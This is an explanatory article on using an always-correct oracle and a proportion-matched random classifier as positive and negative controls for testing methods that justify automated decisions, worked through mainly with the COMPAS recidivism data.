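# Oracle and random classifiers as controls for testing justifications of decisions

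## What the two control classifiers are meant to show

Researchers can test justifications using two artificial decision-makers, an oracle classifier and a random classifier. The oracle is always right. The random classifier decides by chance but makes each kind of decision as often as the real system does. The tester gives both sets of decisions to the procedure that produces the justifications and counts how many in each set it justifies. If the procedure justifies random decisions about as often as correct ones, the existence of a justification is little reason to think a decision was right.

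Such a test is needed because people who are given a decision and a reason for it don't learn what reason would have come with the opposite decision. Suppose a court refuses a defendant bail and gives as its reason that people with four prior convictions who face a felony charge reoffend significantly more often than defendants in general. The defendant checks the public records and finds that this is true. But the defendant can't check whether the court could have justified release with an equally true statement, such as that people with no juvenile record reoffend significantly less often. A bank customer who is refused a loan is in the same position.

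### Explanation and justification

An explanation describes how a decision was made, while a justification gives reasons why the decision is acceptable, whether or not those reasons helped produce it. Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making*, illustrate the difference with a loan. The bank explains that the applicant's income is below the level needed to cover the instalments. The applicant can accept this and still ask who set that level and why. The bank's justification is that it used statistical models and regulatory guidelines to set the level, so that people do not take on debts they cannot afford. Researchers call the degree to which a stated reason reflects how the decision was made its faithfulness. An explanation fails if it is not faithful, but a justification can still be good.

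Zhou and Joachims (2023), in *How to Explain and Justify Almost Any Decision*, prefer the word "justification" because an organisation that must account for its own decision has a motive to present whatever reasons defend it. They point out that most research on explaining AI assumes designers who want to expose the weaknesses of their own systems.

European law has so far required explanations of decisions. Article 86 of the EU AI Act (2024) lets people who suffer a significant adverse decision based on a high-risk AI system demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The article has applied since 2 August 2026, but according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the rules that classify systems as high-risk in law enforcement, the courts and access to essential services apply only from 2 December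 2027. The right may therefore cover few decisions before then. In its Dun & Bradstreet Austria ruling of February 2025, the EU Court of Justice held that the older General Data Protection Regulation lets people subject to an automated decision demand an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complex formula on its own is not enough. Neither law expressly requires a justification, as Tajouri and colleagues note.

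### The case for asking for justifications

Some philosophers think the law has its priorities backwards. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) starts by distinguishing the reasons that move someone to act (motivating reasons) from the reasons that count in favour of the act (normative reasons). In the paper's example, a man who suspects he has a blood-borne disease gives blood because the donation service will test it for him. His motive explains what he did but does not justify it, since he knew he could have gone to his doctor and put nobody at risk.

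An explanation of an automated decision would have to supply the machine's equivalent of a motive, and Babic and colleagues doubt that anyone can extract this from a large model. The standard tools explain a decision after it has been made. LIME, for example, takes a rejected applicant, fits a simple linear formula that gives the same answer as the model for that applicant, and reports the formula's weights as the explanation. A straight line can't follow a curve everywhere, so the next applicant gets a different formula. On their view, LIME only rationalises a single result, although it is presented as explaining how the model works.

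A justification isn't meant to give such an account. Babic and colleagues compare it to review by an appeals court, which considers whether the trial judge's written reasons are sound and ignores what else may have swayed the judge, unless there is evidence of a bribe. They also argue that trust does not depend on understanding. Doctors and patients have relied on paracetamol for decades without a complete theory of how it works. Conversely, people would stop trusting a perfectly transparent system for allocating donor organs once they understood that it penalised anyone who drove a red sports car. They conclude that a model that is both reliable and justifiable deserves trust even if nobody can explain it.

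Babic and colleagues set a fairly high standard for justifications. A justification has to give normative reasons, based on moral reasoning about both the pattern of outcomes and the process behind it. For example, a patient placed low in the queue for a kidney should hear about need and the chance of a successful transplant, and should be able to see that race played no part. They also want justifications to be open to the people they concern, and are sceptical about letting machines write them. They admit that decision-makers can give false justifications, but still see the duty to justify as a check on power, because it forces the decision-maker to commit to a claim that others can challenge.

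Tajouri and colleagues set a different kind of standard, which depends on the person who receives the reasons. A justification can appeal to technical soundness, to a legal or moral norm (including one that nobody had in mind when building the system), to values the recipient shares, or to whatever arguments survive an open exchange between the two sides. It succeeds when the recipient can endorse the reasons on reflection, even though the decision went against them. Their case study is university admission in France, where the ministry can point to a respected matching algorithm and full compliance with the law. Rejected applicants with good marks remain unconvinced because they think merit should have got them in. Tajouri and colleagues also warn of strategic justifications, and imagine an employer whose software rejects everyone from outside an affluent neighbourhood and who claims to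 want to support the local economy.

These are serious requirements, but they cover only whether the reasons are good or whether the recipient can accept them. Neither account covers how often the same procedure would have produced equally good reasons for the opposite decision. Babic and colleagues readily grant that one decision can have several justifications, which is a problem only when the opposite decision has them too.

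Whether wrong decisions are harder to defend than right ones depends on the procedure and the cases, so it has to be settled by counting how often each can be defended. A defender of justifications might argue that any defence of a wrong decision must contain a false fact or a bad inference, which an attentive reader will find. This is plausible for a mathematical proof, but much less so for statistical reasons like those in the bail case. There, the damaging generalisation and the favourable one can both be true of the same defendant, and inferring from the general rate to the individual is no worse for one than for the other, so the reader has no error to find.

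### Classifiers and defence rates

A binary classifier is a procedure that sorts cases into two classes, such as high-risk and low-risk, or approve and refuse. Suppose a court's risk tool rates 100 defendants, of whom 45 later reoffend, so the base rate of reoffending is 45%. The tool labels 40 people high-risk and 60 low-risk. Its decision proportions, the shares it assigns to each class, are therefore 40% and 60%. Of the 40, 28 reoffend, and of the 60, 43 do not, so the tool classified 71 people correctly and has an accuracy of 71%. That figure means little on its own, because labelling everyone low-risk would have given an accuracy of 55%.

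A justification method is any procedure, whether a program or a person, that takes a case and a decision and returns a justification or nothing. It defends a decision if it finds at least one justification that meets its stated requirements. A classifier's defence rate is the share of its decisions that the method defends. Zhou and Joachims call this share "justifiability", which can be confused with the philosophers' use of the word. For Babic and colleagues, a justifiable decision has good moral reasons behind it. A defended decision has only passed a fixed check, and the test is meant to show how much passing should count in the decision's favour.

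### Positive and negative controls

Laboratories face much the same problem with their own instruments. A technician who tests a patient's throat swab for a virus will usually run two other samples alongside it to check the test kit. The positive control is a sample with the virus added, so the kit should react to it. If it doesn't, the kit isn't working, and a blank result for the patient doesn't rule out the virus. The negative control is plain water, so the kit should stay blank. If it reacts, something has contaminated the kit, and a reaction to the patient's swab doesn't show that the patient has the virus.

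Here the justification method is the kit, a defended decision is the reaction, and the reaction should indicate that the decision is correct. The oracle is the positive control because all its decisions match the recorded outcomes. If a method often finds no justification for the oracle's decisions, it is a poor instrument, and its failure to justify a real decision should not count for much against that decision. The random classifier is the negative control. It ignores the details of the case, which is the kind of arbitrariness that a person refused bail or a loan has reason to fear. Giving it the same proportion of each decision as the real system keeps the comparison fair, since one of the two labels may be easier to defend.

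The analogy is imperfect because water contains no virus, whereas a random classifier gets many cases right by luck. A classifier that labelled 40 of the 100 defendants above high-risk at random would, on average, classify about 51 correctly. Even an ideal method, which defended every correct decision and no incorrect one, would give it a defence rate of about 51%. So we shouldn't expect the random classifier's rate to fall to zero, and a high rate is a concern only in comparison with the oracle's.

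Žliobaitė (2015), in *On the relation between accuracy and fairness in binary classification*, used an oracle and a random classifier as baselines for judging classifiers in fairness research. The oracle showed the best possible performance, and the random classifier showed performance without any intelligence. Altering a classifier to remove discrimination often unintentionally changes how many people it accepts. This changes the accuracy that chance alone would achieve, so classifiers with different acceptance rates cannot be compared on accuracy alone. Žliobaitė also described the worst discrimination possible at a given acceptance rate, in which every member of the favoured group is ranked ahead of everyone else, and compared it to evacuating the Titanic strictly by ticket class. Zhou and Joachims later applied such a pair of classifiers to the justifications that people receive for a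 classifier's decisions.

Zhou and Joachims used data from COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a privately maintained tool that scores criminal defendants in the United States from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. In the 2022 workshop version of *How to Explain and Justify Almost Any Decision*, they credit the data to ProPublica, an investigative news organisation that assembled them from public records for its article "Machine Bias". The data cover 7,214 people whom Broward County, Florida, assessed before trial in 2013 and 2014, and show who reoffended within two years. The study compares four decision systems. The original system uses the COMPAS labels, reduced to high-risk and low-risk. The oracle labels only the people who reoffended as high-risk, and the matched random classifier assigns labels at random in the original proportions. The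 race-sorted classifier, called "Racist" in the study, ranks defendants by race and cuts the ranking so that the share of high-risk labels stays the same. Zhou and Joachims applied one justification method to all four systems, allowing it to cite criminal history and the current charge but not race. It found a usable justification for more than four in five of each system's decisions, including those of the random classifier.

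## Building the oracle: deciding what counts as a correct decision

To build an oracle, the tester chooses an outcome to count as the truth, sets the period in which it must happen, and gives each case the decision that matches the record. The first two steps take a lot of judgement, while the last takes only a line of code. Zhou and Joachims chose reoffending as the outcome and two years from arrest as the period.

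### Choosing the outcome

ProPublica made most of the choices behind the COMPAS labels and described them in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016). It counted people as reoffenders if they were arrested for a new crime after the one that led to their COMPAS assessment. It excluded traffic tickets, some municipal ordinance violations, arrests for missing a court hearing, and charges for crimes committed before the assessment. It chose a two-year window mainly because Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, tells practitioners that the score predicts a new offence within that period.

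Other choices would have been just as defensible. A bail decision covers the time until trial, yet the two-year window includes arrests after the case has closed. *It's COMPASlicated* (Bao, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) lists this among the defects of the data. It adds that US courts accept few grounds for detaining people before trial, among them preventing violent crime and flight. ProPublica counted 2,809 reoffenders of all kinds in its main sample of 6,172 people, but only 652 violent reoffenders in a related sample, so an oracle built for violent crime would issue less than a quarter as many high-risk labels as the one in the study.

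Whichever crimes the tester picks, the data record arrests, so the oracle labels people who reoffend without being caught as low-risk. Bao and colleagues point out that arrests also depend on where the police patrol and whom they stop. Criminal history has the same fault, which is a problem for a test of justifications. They quote Sandra Mayson, a former public defender in New Orleans, who said that three past arrests suggested only that a black man had been living in the city, whereas for a white man they were a very bad sign. If heavy policing gives someone both a long record and a new arrest, a justification that cites the record will match the oracle's label. The method will then appear to recognise dangerous people when it has partly recognised heavily policed ones.

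Some outcomes are never observed. A bank never learns whether an applicant it turned away would have repaid the loan, and a court never learns what a detained defendant would have done if released. Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) discuss this problem, called selective labels, in *Ground(less) Truth*, along with several others that arise when a decision affects the outcome. Suppose a school labels a pupil as likely to fail, gives her a tutor, and she passes. An oracle that copies the recorded outcome treats the school's label as a mistake, even if she would have failed without the tutor. The oracle is much more reliable when the answer exists before anyone decides and the decision can't change it, as when people estimate the number of jellybeans in a jar.

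Researchers often skip these questions. Guerdan and colleagues reviewed 72 experiments on people making decisions with the help of AI, and found that 66 treated the recorded label as the outcome that mattered and assumed that the decision did not affect it. They recommend the Oracle Test, a thought experiment from earlier research on child-welfare screening, in which researchers imagine a model that predicts the recorded label perfectly and list what would still worry them about using it. Each item on the list is a way in which an "always right" classifier could be wrong. They also suggest checking a model against several outcomes. Here, that would mean building several oracles, for instance one for any re-arrest and one for violent re-arrest, and seeing whether the method's defence rate changes much between them.

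Clerical mistakes matter less. ProPublica matched COMPAS scores to criminal records by name and date of birth, and found wrong matches in 3.75% of 400 randomly chosen cases. Not all of these would produce a wrong label, but those that do add a few incorrect decisions to the oracle's, which moves its defence rate slightly towards the rate for incorrect decisions.

### The surplus reoffenders in the COMPAS data

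A bigger problem with the COMPAS data, which most of their users missed for three years, is that the two-year dataset wrongly includes 998 reoffenders. Barenstein (2019) found the error in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* by plotting the dates on which people were assessed. ProPublica stopped collecting criminal records on 1 April 2016, so it could not have followed anyone assessed after 1 April 2014 for two years. It correctly dropped such people if they had not reoffended, but it kept the 998 who had.

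With these people included, 3,251 of 7,214 defendants reoffended within two years, or 45.1%. Without them, 2,253 of 6,216 did, or 36.2%. The exact cutoff makes little difference, since moving it back to mid-January 2014 gives 36.3%. Barenstein also estimated the rate using survival analysis on the larger dataset ProPublica had started from, and got 34%.

The oracle's decisions are all still correct despite the error, because the 998 people did reoffend and "high-risk" is the right label for them under ProPublica's definition. But the sample contains too many of them, so the oracle's overall defence rate gives too much weight to high-risk decisions. A method that justifies its decisions by comparing groups' reoffending rates, as Zhou and Joachims's does, will also take those rates from inflated data. A defendant who checked the reasons against the public dataset would find that they held,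 because the dataset has the same surplus.

Zhou and Joachims started from the 7,214 people and removed those with ordinary traffic offences, missing scores, or charge and arrest dates more than 30 days apart, which left 6,172. None of these filters uses the assessment date, so they don't remove the surplus. ProPublica's own sample of the same size has a reoffending rate of 45.5%. Neither effect is necessarily large, and the comparison between the four classifiers may well still hold, but anyone who repeats the study should first drop everybody assessed after 1 April 2014.

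Bao and colleagues would go further and stop using the data as a general benchmark, because results obtained without knowledge of the justice system can mislead the public debate about it. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey of the data used in fairness research, says that COMPAS drew attention to an important problem but has serious limits as an all-purpose test. The data are good enough to show how a justification method can be tested, but they are a poor basis for conclusions about how justifiable real bail decisions are.

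### Correct decisions that the evidence did not support

Even with perfect records, a decision can turn out to be correct without having been justified when it was made. Suppose that everything known about a defendant points to a 30% chance of reoffending, and that "high-risk" means more likely than not to reoffend. If the defendant then reoffends, the oracle's label of "high-risk" is correct, but nobody could have justified it beforehand, because seven in ten people with the same file do not reoffend.

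Suppose that 60 of 100 defendants have files like this one, while the files of the other 40 indicate an 80% chance of reoffending. If the numbers come out exactly as expected, 18 people in the first group and 32 in the second reoffend.

| | 30% chance | 80% chance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Reoffend, so the oracle says "high-risk" | 18 | 32 | 50 |
| Do not reoffend, so the oracle says "low-risk" | 42 | 8 | 50 |
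| Oracle decisions that the evidence supports | 42 | 32 | 74 |
| Oracle decisions that the evidence opposes | 18 | 8 | 26 |

An ideal justification method, working only from the files, would defend 74 of the oracle's decisions and would have to decline the other 26. For example, the 18 reoffenders in the first group have the same files as the 42 people who did not reoffend, so a method that defended "high-risk" for the 18 would also defend it for the 42. A method that defended every correct decision and no incorrect one would need information about future outcomes that the files don't contain.

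The figure of 74% is also the accuracy of the best possible classifier for these files. In general, if a method never defends both labels for the same file, defending a label amounts to predicting it. On average, such a method can't defend a larger share of the oracle's decisions than the best classifier gets right. A very high defence rate for the oracle therefore suggests that the method can defend both labels for many files. Zhou and Joachims's method defended over 90% of the oracle's decisions, on data where COMPAS is right about 65% of the time. Unless the defendants' files predict reoffending far better than COMPAS does, the method must have been able to defend either label for many of them.

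The meaning of the labels also affects how many of the oracle's decisions deserve a defence. Bao and colleagues cite research in which the predicted chance of re-arrest for "high-risk" people ranged from 10% to 42%, depending on the tool. If "high-risk" means a chance above 10%, the label is justified for all 100 defendants in the example, and the evidence contradicts all 50 of the oracle's low-risk decisions. Before the test, the tester should write down the threshold the real system uses.

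One could object that the oracle is then the wrong standard, since we blame decision-makers for ignoring evidence, not for failing to foresee the future. Guerdan and colleagues take a middle position and want measures of decision quality to cover both the process and the outcome. The oracle covers only the outcome, but it has a great practical advantage: two testers who agree on the outcome and the window will build exactly the same oracle, with no model to argue about.

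### The best decision the evidence allows

The alternative is a reference classifier that makes the best decision the available evidence allows. Write *x* for the evidence in a file and *Y* = 1 if the person reoffends. The person's risk is then

*r*(*x*) = Pr(*Y* = 1 | *X* = *x*),

the probability of reoffending among people with that evidence. The classifier says "high-risk" when *r*(*x*) is above a threshold *t*. Setting *t* at 50% makes the fewest mistakes. If missing a reoffender is three times as bad as wrongly flagging someone else, the right threshold is 25%, because at that point the two expected costs are equal.

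With a threshold of 50%, the best-evidence classifier labels the 40 defendants with an 80% chance high-risk and the other 60 low-risk. It is wrong about 26 of the 100 defendants, but the ideal method defends all 100 decisions. If a classifier assigned 40 high-risk labels at random, the ideal method would defend 52 of its decisions on average, which is 22 fewer than for the oracle and 48 fewer than for the best-evidence classifier. A tester who used only the oracle as a reference would therefore underrate the ideal method.

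Nobody knows *r*(*x*), so the tester has to estimate it from past cases, and the estimate inherits any errors in the labels. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018), a critical review of fairness research, treats errors in the recorded outcome as perhaps the most serious obstacle to fair risk scores and offers no perfect solution. Errors in the evidence are easier to handle, but only if the outcome is accurate. Estimation can also make faults in the data worse. According to *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026), regression models amplify the racial bias in the COMPAS data.

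Estimates can also differ for the same person. Bao and colleagues note that many models reach the same overall accuracy while making different predictions. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) reports that individual models trained on the COMPAS data had radically different error rates for different groups, while averaging over many models improved accuracy and removed most of the unfairness. A tester should therefore train many models on resampled data, use their average, and report how often the models disagree about a case. Where they split about evenly, the evidence does not determine the correct decision, and it would be unfair to mark a method down for defending either decision.

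The tester also has to decide what counts as available evidence. Northpointe has pointed out that the public COMPAS data lack several of the risk factors that the tool considers, so a classifier built from those data has less information than the tool had. A real decision isn't unjustified just because it differs from that classifier's. The test can also become circular if the justification method and the reference classifier learn from the same cases. They will pick up the same chance patterns and agree more than they should, so each needs its own training data.

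Because the best-evidence classifier involves so many choices, it works better alongside the oracle than as a replacement for it. The oracle's defence rate is easy to reproduce, and the best-evidence classifier helps to show how much of the shortfall from 100% is due to the method.

### When the oracle issues different proportions of decisions

Because the oracle copies the outcomes, its share of high-risk decisions equals the base rate. The real system may label a different share high-risk, and the tester can't adjust the oracle to match without making some of its decisions wrong. In Barenstein's corrected data, COMPAS labels 43.3% of people high-risk and 36.2% reoffended, a gap of about seven points. The gap is only about one point in ProPublica's full two-year dataset (46.0% and 45.1%) because the surplus reoffenders inflate the base rate.

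For accuracy, Žliobaitė adjusts for unequal proportions with Cohen's kappa, which measures a classifier's improvement over a random one that assigns labels in the same proportions, as a share of the greatest possible improvement. COMPAS has an accuracy of 65.8% on the corrected data. Random labels in its proportions would be right about 52% of the time, which gives a kappa of about 0.29. The formula doesn't carry over to defence rates, because the chance that a label is right by luck gives no information about the chance that it is defended.

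A simpler adjustment works for defence rates. The tester reports the oracle's rates for high-risk and low-risk decisions separately, then combines them in the real system's proportions. Suppose a method defends 95% of the oracle's high-risk decisions and 80% of its low-risk ones. On the corrected data the oracle's overall rate is 0.362 × 95% + 0.638 × 80%, or 85.4%. In COMPAS's proportions it is 0.433 × 95% + 0.567 × 80%, or 86.5%. The correction is always the gap between the proportions multiplied by the gap between the two defence rates. Here that is about 7 points times 15%, or only about one point. For a medical test that flags 30% of patients when 5% have the disease, the same gap in defence rates would shift the result by almost four points. Reporting the two rates separately is worthwhile in any case, because an overall rate can hide that a method defends one label almost automatically.

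### Questions with no recorded answer

Many of the decisions that people most want justified, such as whether a police ban on a demonstration violated the right to assemble, can't be checked against a later event. One solution is to treat an authority's decision as the correct one. In *Can Doctrine Harness Silicon Law Clerks?*, Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kruse (2026) had language models predict how the European Court of Human Rights would rule in 13 cases about freedom of assembly, and used the Court's actual rulings as the ground truth. They found that giving the models relevant legal doctrine brought both the predicted rulings and the stated reasons closer to the Court's.

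An oracle built this way would copy the Court, so "correct" would mean "as the Court ruled". This is reasonable for testing software meant to help lawyers anticipate the Court's rulings or help national authorities comply with them. Such an oracle can't test the Court's own justifications, because the Court would agree with it by definition. How to interpret the result also depends on an old dispute that Engel and colleagues review. Formalists hold that the law determines the ruling, while the strongest legal realist view is that judges decide according to their politics and add the doctrine afterwards. If that view is right, a method that defends the Court's rulings more easily than the opposite ones may only have learned the judges' preferences.

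A language model that writes the justifications may also have seen the judgment in training. It can then repeat the Court's reasons when it defends the real ruling, but has nothing similar to draw on for the opposite one. The method would appear to favour correct decisions only because the model was repeating reasons from its training data. Engel and colleagues had the same worry about predictions, and based their main analysis on two models whose training data ended before the 13 cases. Thirteen cases are also very few for estimating a defence rate, since each one moves it by almost eight percentage points.

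Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, used similar material but, unlike Engel and colleagues, did not treat the court's decision as the correct answer. They took 15 appeals, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland, in which at least one judge had dissented. They chose these cases because a dissent shows that competent experts disagreed, and concluded that there was no uncontroversial answer to score against. They argue that asking whether an argument leads the decision-maker to the right answer more often is meaningful for easy questions but not for hard ones. So they had some language models write arguments of varying quality for both sides, and measured how far other models, acting as judges, changed their decisions depending on which model had argued for which side.

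An oracle for these 15 cases would only record which side had more votes. A tester can still build a random classifier for them and count how often a method produces an acceptable justification for both answers, since neither requires knowing who was right. A high count would mean less here than in the COMPAS study, because a hard case may have good reasons on both sides. To find out whether a method favours correct answers, the tester has to use questions whose answers competent people don't dispute, and hope that the method behaves much the same on harder ones.

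## Building the random classifier and matching its proportions

A random classifier takes less judgement to build than an oracle because it needs no recorded outcomes. The main task is to match the real system's decision proportions, since a mismatch can ruin the comparison.

### Why the proportions must match

Suppose a court's risk tool labels two of ten defendants high-risk. A justification method can support "low-risk" for all ten, because every file contains something favourable, but "high-risk" for only five.

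| Defendant | Reoffended? | Can the method defend "high-risk"? | Can it defend "low-risk"? | Tool's label | Does the method defend the tool's label? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | High | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | No | Yes | High | No |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Low | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Low | Yes |
| 5 | No | Yes | Yes | Low | Yes |
| 6 | No | No | Yes | Low | Yes |
| 7 | No | Yes | Yes | Low | Yes |
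| 8 | No | No | Yes | Low | Yes |
| 9 | No | Yes | Yes | Low | Yes |
| 10 | No | No | Yes | Low | Yes |

The method can defend either label for the odd-numbered defendants (two-sided cases), but only "low-risk" for the even-numbered ones (one-sided cases). Two-sided cases add the same amount to every classifier's defence rate, so any difference between classifiers comes from the one-sided cases.

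The method defends nine of the tool's ten labels. If the tester used a fair coin as the random classifier, the method would defend only 7.5 labels on average, because each one-sided defendant would have an even chance of getting the label the method can't defend. The coin does worse only because it issues more high-risk labels. Its lower accuracy makes no difference, since the method can defend "high-risk" for half of the people who reoffended and half of those who didn't. But the tool is right about eight defendants and the coin about five, so the tester might wrongly conclude that accurate decisions are easier to defend. If the random classifier instead labels 20% of people high-risk, as the tool does, the method defends nine of its labels on average.

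In general, if the method can defend "high-risk" for a share *H* of the cases and "low-risk" for a share *L*, and the random classifier labels a share *π* high-risk, its expected defence rate is

*D* = *πH* + (1 − *π*)*L*.

The proportions matter unless *H* and *L* are equal. The oracle in this example issues four high-risk labels, and the method defends eight of its ten decisions, compared with nine for the matched random classifier. Reweighting the oracle's two defence rates to the tool's proportions raises its total to nine as well.

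### Drawing labels or shuffling them

A tester can build the random classifier in two ways. In an independent draw, each case gets the label "high-risk" with a fixed probability *π*, regardless of the other cases' labels. Žliobaitė used this method. In a shuffle, the tester randomly reassigns the real system's decisions among the cases.

A shuffle is better when the tester has a complete batch of decisions, because it reproduces the proportions exactly. Drawing each label independently, with a 40% chance of "high-risk", typically gives 100 defendants about five high-risk labels too many or too few. In the ten-defendant example, a shuffle assigns exactly two high-risk labels, so the method can always defend at least eight. Independent draws could by chance give "high-risk" to all five one-sided defendants. Shuffling also works unchanged when there are more than two possible decisions.

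A draw is better when cases arrive one at a time, as in an experiment that assigns each participant a label on arrival. It is also the only option if the tester knows the real system's overall rate but not its decisions on the test cases. Zhou and Joachims's description of their random classifier fits either construction.

*The Dutch Draw* (van de Bijl, Klein and colleagues, 2022) builds a baseline for prediction models by labelling a fixed number of randomly chosen cases positive, which is equivalent to shuffling a fixed set of labels. It uses the number that gives the best expected score, so that the baseline is as hard to beat as possible. For accuracy, this usually means giving every case the more common label. That baseline is useful for judging a predictor but not for testing justifications, because it would show only how often the method can defend that one label.

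### How often random labels are correct

Some random labels are correct by luck. Write *π*₀ for the base rate. Because the label has nothing to do with the outcome, the chance that a person reoffends and gets the label "high-risk" is *π*₀ × *π*. The chance that a person does not reoffend and gets "low-risk" is (1 − *π*₀) × (1 − *π*). Adding the two gives Žliobaitė's formula for expected accuracy:

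*A* = *π*₀*π* + (1 − *π*₀)(1 − *π*).

Van de Bijl and colleagues derive the same average for a shuffle. If 45% of people reoffend and the classifier labels 45% high-risk, the expected accuracy is 0.2025 + 0.3025, or 0.505. If both figures are 10%, the expected accuracy is 0.01 + 0.81, or 0.82.

The classifier is no better at telling reoffenders from other defendants in the second case. Of 100 defendants, 10 reoffend and 10 get a high-risk label, but on average only one person is in both groups. The classifier misses nine of the ten reoffenders and wrongly flags nine other people. Its accuracy is still 82%, because it correctly labels one reoffender and 81 of the 90 people who don't reoffend. Its balanced accuracy is only 50%, the average of the share of correct labels among reoffenders (10%) and among everyone else (90%). Van de Bijl and colleagues show that balanced accuracy is 50% for any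 random classifier, whatever its proportions.

Accuracy can be misleading when outcomes are rare. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung et al., 2020) used COMPAS data in which police rearrested 11% of defendants for a violent offence. COMPAS was 89% accurate, about the same as predicting that nobody would be rearrested. Laypeople who got no feedback on their predictions were 60% accurate, while random labels issued at the base rate would be about 80% accurate. But the laypeople consistently overestimated the risk and issued too many high-risk labels, so the comparison doesn't show that they did worse than chance. If they labelled 45% of people high-risk (an invented figure), a random classifier with matching proportions would be only 54% accurate.

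Rare outcomes also weaken the test of justifications. When the base rate and the share of high-risk labels are both 10%, the random classifier and the oracle agree on 82% of cases. Even a method that defended every correct decision and no incorrect one would defend the oracle only 18 percentage points more often than the random classifier, compared with 49.5 points when the base rate and the share of high-risk labels are both 45%. The tester then needs a much larger sample or one with extra reoffenders. If the sample has extra reoffenders, the random classifier should match the proportions of the real system's decisions on that sample.

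### Repeating the draw

The defence rate of a random classifier also depends on which labels happen to go to which people. In the COMPAS study, 389 of the 1,235 test cases were one-sided, and in each of these the random label had a roughly even chance of being the defensible one. With independent draws, the number defended has a standard deviation of about √(389 × 0.5 × 0.5), or 9.9 cases, which is 0.8 percentage points of 1,235. About one draw in twenty would miss the average by more than 1.6 points. With only 100 test cases and the same share of one-sided ones, about one in twenty would miss it by more than 5.5 points, enough to reverse a comparison between two similar methods.

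Shuffling reduces this variation if one label is easier to defend. If the method could defend only "low-risk" in all 389 cases, the standard deviation would fall to about eight cases. If it could defend only "low-risk" in half of them and only the other label in the rest, shuffling would make almost no difference.

It costs little to repeat the shuffle thousands of times:

1. Run the method on every case twice, once for each label, and record which labels it can defend.
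2. Shuffle the real system's labels, look up which of them the method can defend in their new places, and calculate the defence rate.
3. Do this 9,999 times.
4. Report the average rate and the interval that contains the middle 95% of the rates.

The method runs only in the first step. If its results vary between runs, as they may with a language model, the tester should run it several times for each label and record how often it succeeds.

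The same shuffles show whether the method defends the real system's decisions more often than chance would explain. If *b* of the *w* shuffles have a defence rate at least as high as the real system's, the p-value is (*b* + 1)/(*w* + 1). *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves that this p-value is exact under certain conditions. One is that no two shuffles are equivalent, which is almost certain with hundreds of cases. Adding 1 to both numbers counts the real arrangement as one of the possible shuffles. *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) reports that many software packages omit this step and can give a p-value of zero. If none of 9,999 shuffles reaches the real system's defence rate, the correct p-value is 1 in 10,000.

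This interval covers only the variation from assigning labels at random. The result would also vary with the sample of defendants, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 points in the COMPAS study. Reshuffling the labels more times does not reduce this variation between samples. To estimate it, the tester can repeatedly resample the cases with replacement and recalculate *D* from the formula above.

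### Matching within groups

A random classifier can match the proportions overall while getting them wrong in each court. Suppose courts A and B each hear the cases of 100 defendants, and the defendants in court A have longer criminal records.

| | Court A | Court B | Both courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real system's share of high-risk labels | 70% | 10% | 40% |
| Cases where the method can defend "high-risk" | 90% | 50% | 70% |
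| Cases where the method can defend "low-risk" | 50% | 90% | 70% |
| Random classifier's defence rate, with 40% high-risk labels in each court | 66% | 74% | 70% |
| Random classifier's defence rate, with each court's own share | 78% | 86% | 82% |

If the method defended 82% of the real system's decisions, a tester who matched only the overall proportions would find a 12-point advantage over chance. The whole advantage could come from information about which court a defendant was in. Shuffling the labels separately within each court removes any advantage from that information.

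Matching within racial groups needs more care. ProPublica found that black defendants were far more likely than white defendants to be wrongly labeled higher-risk by COMPAS. A random classifier matched within each race keeps any difference in how often the groups are labeled high-risk, so it can't show whether the method helps to defend that difference. With the study's race-sorted classifier, this matching would be almost pointless, because nearly everyone of the same race already has the same label and shuffling within races would produce nearly the same decisions.

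It makes sense to report results for both overall and within-group matching. Overall matching compares the real system with labels that ignore the group, while within-group matching tests whether anything about individuals matters beyond their group. The groups must be reasonably large, because a person alone in a group always gets their original label back.

### Random errors and realistic errors

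The random classifier's main weakness is that it errs on easy and hard cases alike. Real decision-makers tend to err on hard cases, where the evidence is mixed or misleading and a wrong decision is easier to defend. Testing with the random classifier can therefore make a method look better than it is.

Suppose that 60 of 100 cases are easy and 40 are hard, and that a method can defend the wrong decision in 20% of the easy cases and 80% of the hard ones. If errors fall at random, the method defends 44% of them. If a real system makes 30 errors, 25 of them on hard cases, the method defends 21, or 70%.

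There is good evidence that errors cluster in this way. *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018) compared COMPAS's predictions with those of people recruited online. According to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018), the people's pooled predictions were 67% accurate, COMPAS's were 65.2% accurate, and the two agreed on 69.2% of 1,000 defendants. If their errors had been independent, they would have agreed on about 55%. These figures imply that both were wrong about some 185 defendants, rather than the 115 or so expected from independent errors. Presumably both were misled by people who reoffended despite a short record or didn't reoffend despite a long one.

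Researchers measure such overlap with error consistency, which *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) describes. This is Cohen's kappa again, calculated on whether each classifier is right or wrong about each case. For COMPAS and the online participants, it is (0.692 − 0.552)/(1 − 0.552), or about 0.31. A value of 0 means the errors are independent, and 1 means both make errors on exactly the same cases.

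When a question has several wrong answers, models choose some more often than others. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 language models on questions with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. A wrong answer picked at random is therefore a poor substitute for one a good model would give, and it is probably harder to defend.

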